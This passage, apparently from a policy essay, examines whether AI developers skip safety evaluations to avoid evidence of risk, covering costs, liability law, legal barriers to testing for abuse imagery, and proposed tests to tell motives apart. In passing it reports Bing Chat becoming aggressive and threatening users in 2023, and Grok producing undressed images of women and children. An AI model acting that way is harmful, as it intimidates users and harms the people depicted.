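Thinking further ahead can also make a developer more reluctant to test for risks, because a bad result published today may lead to stricter rules for every later model. Casper and colleagues discuss a similar objection to requiring more documentation, which is that the information could lead to new restrictions or lawsuits. They reply that people would be choosing those restrictions because of the evidence, as they should in a democracy. That is a good answer, but in giving it they concede that evidence of risk can hurt the company that produces it.

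### Reasons to test when nobody requires it

Developers also use tests to find and fix problems, which most of the theoretical models leave out. In the running example, a developer with a duty to publish runs a free test only if *D* is above 1, because a bad result would prevent the release. If the developer can make a hazardous AI model safe at a cost of 0.4 and then release it, testing yields 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88 on average. Not testing yields 1 − 0.3*D*, so the developer tests if *D* is above 0.4. Test avoidance should therefore be most common for hazards that are hard to fix.

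A developer can lose a great deal from a hazard it missed. In December 2025, xAI gave its Grok chatbot an image-editing feature, and users asked it to undress women and children in photographs. Regulators around the world opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, as CNA's *There's one easy solution to the AI porn problem* describes. Staff who use a model before its release are also exposed to its hazards, and an engineer who notices one may report it whether or not the company ran a formal test.

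Business customers and insurers may reward careful testing. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on nuclear power by Decker and Rauhut, who found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly consider how well an operator manages risk, as well as whether it meets the minimum rules. Good documentation could reduce an operator's liability and help it get insurance and finance. Kierans and colleagues expect AI developers to benefit in the same way, but their evidence comes from other industries.

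A frightening result can even be good publicity, because it shows that a model is powerful. Hiscott notes that some leaders of AI companies emphasise the dangers of their own technology. She offers the cynical explanation that this makes them look like the only people able to solve the problem and gives them influence over regulation. A developer with this motive would welcome some of the results that the theory predicts it will avoid.

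If developers tested mainly for publicity, they would concentrate on dangerous abilities that also impress customers. The record from mid-2026 fits this only partly. Developers reported testing for hacking more often than for manipulation, but they reported testing for deception and misalignment, which are hard to present as selling points, just as often as for hacking.

### Time, money and immature methods

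Competition gives developers an ordinary reason to test less. Kierans and colleagues argue that it encourages companies to prioritize improving their models' abilities over thorough safety work, and according to press reports in 2025, pressure to release models quickly reduced the time for internal evaluation. If time and money are the main obstacles, developers should skip the slowest and most expensive tests first. This fits the absence of human uplift trials from the mid-2026 record.

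However, the cost and strategy explanations partly overlap. A company decides whether a test is too expensive by comparing its price with what the result is worth to the company, and the result is worth less if other people's losses would not hurt the company.

Developers may also lack a test they trust. Jackson and colleagues explain that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can usually list the ways a system might fail and estimate the chance of each. AI models work in open-ended settings, where nobody can list every possible failure, and most research on catastrophic risks from AI still doesn't attach probabilities to its scenarios. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found that many benchmarks meant to measure safety mostly reflected a model's general ability. A developer could reasonably expect to learn little from such a test.

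This explanation works best for gaps that all developers share. It works less well for manipulation, since three companies had found some way to test for it. OpenAI and Meta, which reported no separate evaluation of manipulation, may have thought those methods were poor.

Testing methods are immature partly because researchers have chosen to work on other things. Hiscott cites an analysis which found that only 2 per cent of 100 prominent AI papers mentioned any negative potential of the technology. Researchers who have mostly benefited from technology may worry about it less. The gaps in testing would then reflect their interests and incentives, without anyone deliberately avoiding a bad result.

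### Results that could help an attacker

A detailed weapons evaluation could help an attacker, which is a good reason to keep some results private. But that risk seldom explains why a developer didn't run a test, because the developer can test in secret.

Worry about dangerous information also doesn't explain keeping results from a government that can protect them, since a developer with only that worry should be willing to use a secure official channel. Casper and colleagues propose giving the authorities developers' full documents and the public a redacted version. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored the House bill, argues that private testing organisations lack the security clearances to replace government reviews.

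### When running the test is a crime

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case in which the law stops developers from testing what an AI model can produce. Developers usually test a safeguard by asking the model for the forbidden output and seeing whether it complies. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues explain in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) that intentionally generating this material is illegal in the United States, even for a test. Some developers therefore test a substitute, and others avoid the subject.

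Few other organisations can do the testing for developers. The American hotline that receives reports of abuse is allowed to hold the material but not to generate it, so it cannot test models directly. Law enforcement agencies are allowed to generate it, but Kale and colleagues say they may lack the money or technical skill. The hazard is real. The hotline received more than 440,000 reports connected with AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023 and 2024.

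Tests with legal substitutes can answer part of the question. An image model might combine what it learned from harmless pictures of children and from adult pornography, even if its training data contained no abuse. To study this kind of combination legally, Kale and colleagues trained models on pictures of people with blonde hair and pictures of people wearing glasses, but none showing both. The models could still generate blonde people in glasses. Removing every example of a forbidden combination from the training data may therefore not be enough to prevent a model from generating it. The experiment does not show whether a particular company's safeguards would block requests for it.

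In a CNA commentary, a technology policy researcher argues that fear of prosecution discourages companies from testing thoroughly, and calls on Congress to protect those who test responsibly. The Grok scandal shows the limits of this explanation. Many of the images may have been legal, according to the commentary, so xAI could probably have tested for much of the problem without breaking the law.

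Britain has moved to remove the legal barrier to testing. In November 2025, CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) reported that criminal liability prevented developers from testing their systems, and that the government would let "authorised testers" from industry and child protection charities do so. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) set out a proposed legal defence for testing that also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* when it received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. An Act's provisions can start on different dates, so companies may not yet be able to test.

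These laws don't explain why a developer would report no evaluation of hacking, deception or help with AI research. For most hazards, the legal risk comes from what a company might learn from a test, not from running it.

### Whether the law rewards ignorance

A written record of a danger can hurt a company in court. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that an engineer's email about a design problem may later implicate the company. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, an American case in which internal communications about a risk counted against the manufacturer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes similar behaviour after cyberattacks, when companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. According to the paper, there is no reason to expect AI companies to behave differently, but it doesn't show that they suppress findings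 in this way.

Failing to test can also count against a company. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer's failure to test its model rigorously against attack would be strong evidence that it had breached its duty of care. The developer would not necessarily be excused because competitors had skipped the same test. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American ruling against a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved.

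A developer also cannot easily claim that nobody could have foreseen what its model did. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) discusses a 1949 case in which a burning rat turned a foreseeable danger into an accident. The strange sequence of events did not reduce the defendant's liability. By the same reasoning, if people know that a type of AI model behaves erratically, a court could treat the resulting harm as foreseeable even if no one predicted the details.

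These arguments are about how courts would apply old principles to AI, so developers can't be sure which danger is greater. Much depends on how likely a victim is to prove that a missing test would have prevented the harm. That may be harder than producing an email in which someone warned of the harm, and a company that thinks so has a reason to prefer ignorance. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this incentive by lowering penalties for companies that discover violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them.

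### Do companies avoid producing evidence of risk?

Casper and colleagues argue that developers do practice strategic ignorance, at least when nobody requires them to keep records. Companies control much of the information about their models and can be selective about what they release. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat became aggressive with some users and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Governments that wait for stronger evidence before regulating depend on companies that have little reason to provide it.

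They propose regulating how developers work before deciding what developers may build. Developers would have to assess risks, document their assessments and let outsiders see the results. Courts could then compare a company's records with those of its competitors. Because developers would be required to assess risks, they could not comply by staying ignorant.

Juraku and Sugawara found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the system for overseeing nuclear power in Japan encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted while operators followed the formal procedures. Kierans and colleagues cite this research and fear the same could happen when AI companies use advanced models internally, where regulators can't see them. An organisation can overlook a danger this way without anyone ordering it to, if its staff learn which questions cause trouble.

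The main weakness of both arguments is that they rely on evidence from other industries or on cases of non-disclosure. The legal advice warns companies about putting dangers in writing, *Grimshaw* concerned a danger the company had already discussed, and the Bing Chat case concerned an incident that users had already seen. None of these shows an AI developer deciding not to run a test because it feared the result.

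Several AI companies have also published unfavourable results about their own models, unlike the tobacco companies to which critics compare them. Critics can reply that a company may disclose risks that make its product look powerful and still neglect other risks.

Someone can demand strong evidence before strict rules are imposed and still support testing. Casper and colleagues criticise a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy, but acknowledge that it also calls for evaluations, red-teaming and incident reporting. They object that it gives regulators no particular role in making these happen. If developers have a reason not to test, encouragement alone is unlikely to produce the missing evidence.

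### How to tell strategic gaps from innocent ones

The competing explanations make different predictions about what happens when circumstances change.

| Change | If developers are avoiding bad news | If the reason is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider offers a free test and will publish the result | They decline, especially where they expect to fail | They accept, if cost was the obstacle |
| A duty to report results takes effect | They run fewer tests that might produce a reportable result | They run about as many as before |
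| A bad result starts to trigger expensive safeguards | They test less for that hazard | They test as much as before |
| The government opens a secure channel for dangerous results | They still withhold results | They share them, if security was the obstacle |
| A new law makes a forbidden test legal | They still do not run it | They start running it, if the law was the obstacle |

An offer of free testing would be especially informative if an outsider made it twice, once promising to publish the results and once promising to keep them secret. Developers that accepted only the secret test would probably be worried about disclosure rather than the test's cost or quality.

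Comparing how often developers test for different hazards is less conclusive. A bad rating for biological weapons or hacking can force a company to add safeguards or limit a product, so developers who were simply avoiding such findings should test for these hazards least. Yet they reported testing for both more often than for manipulation, which counts against the simplest version of the theory. But the most serious hazards also attract the most outside pressure and have better-developed tests, and the record does not show how thorough each evaluation was.

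New reporting laws could provide a better comparison. Researchers could compare testing before and after a law takes effect, both for hazards it covers and for hazards it leaves out. They would need internal records of the tests that developers planned, ran and cancelled, because a reporting duty can increase the number of published evaluations even while developers run fewer, by making them publish results they would once have withheld. New York's law may offer little help, because the largest developers already have similar duties in California.

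Britain's legal defence for testing image models could offer a cleaner comparison once developers can rely on it. If testing rises there but not in countries where testing is still illegal, the criminal law was a real obstacle. If authorised developers still don't test, they must have another reason.

Neither Casper and colleagues nor the best-known surveys of AI companies' disclosures provide such a study. Whether AI developers test less because they fear what the tests would show therefore appears to be an open question. Companies' internal records could help answer it, particularly records of managers explaining why they rejected a test that staff had proposed.
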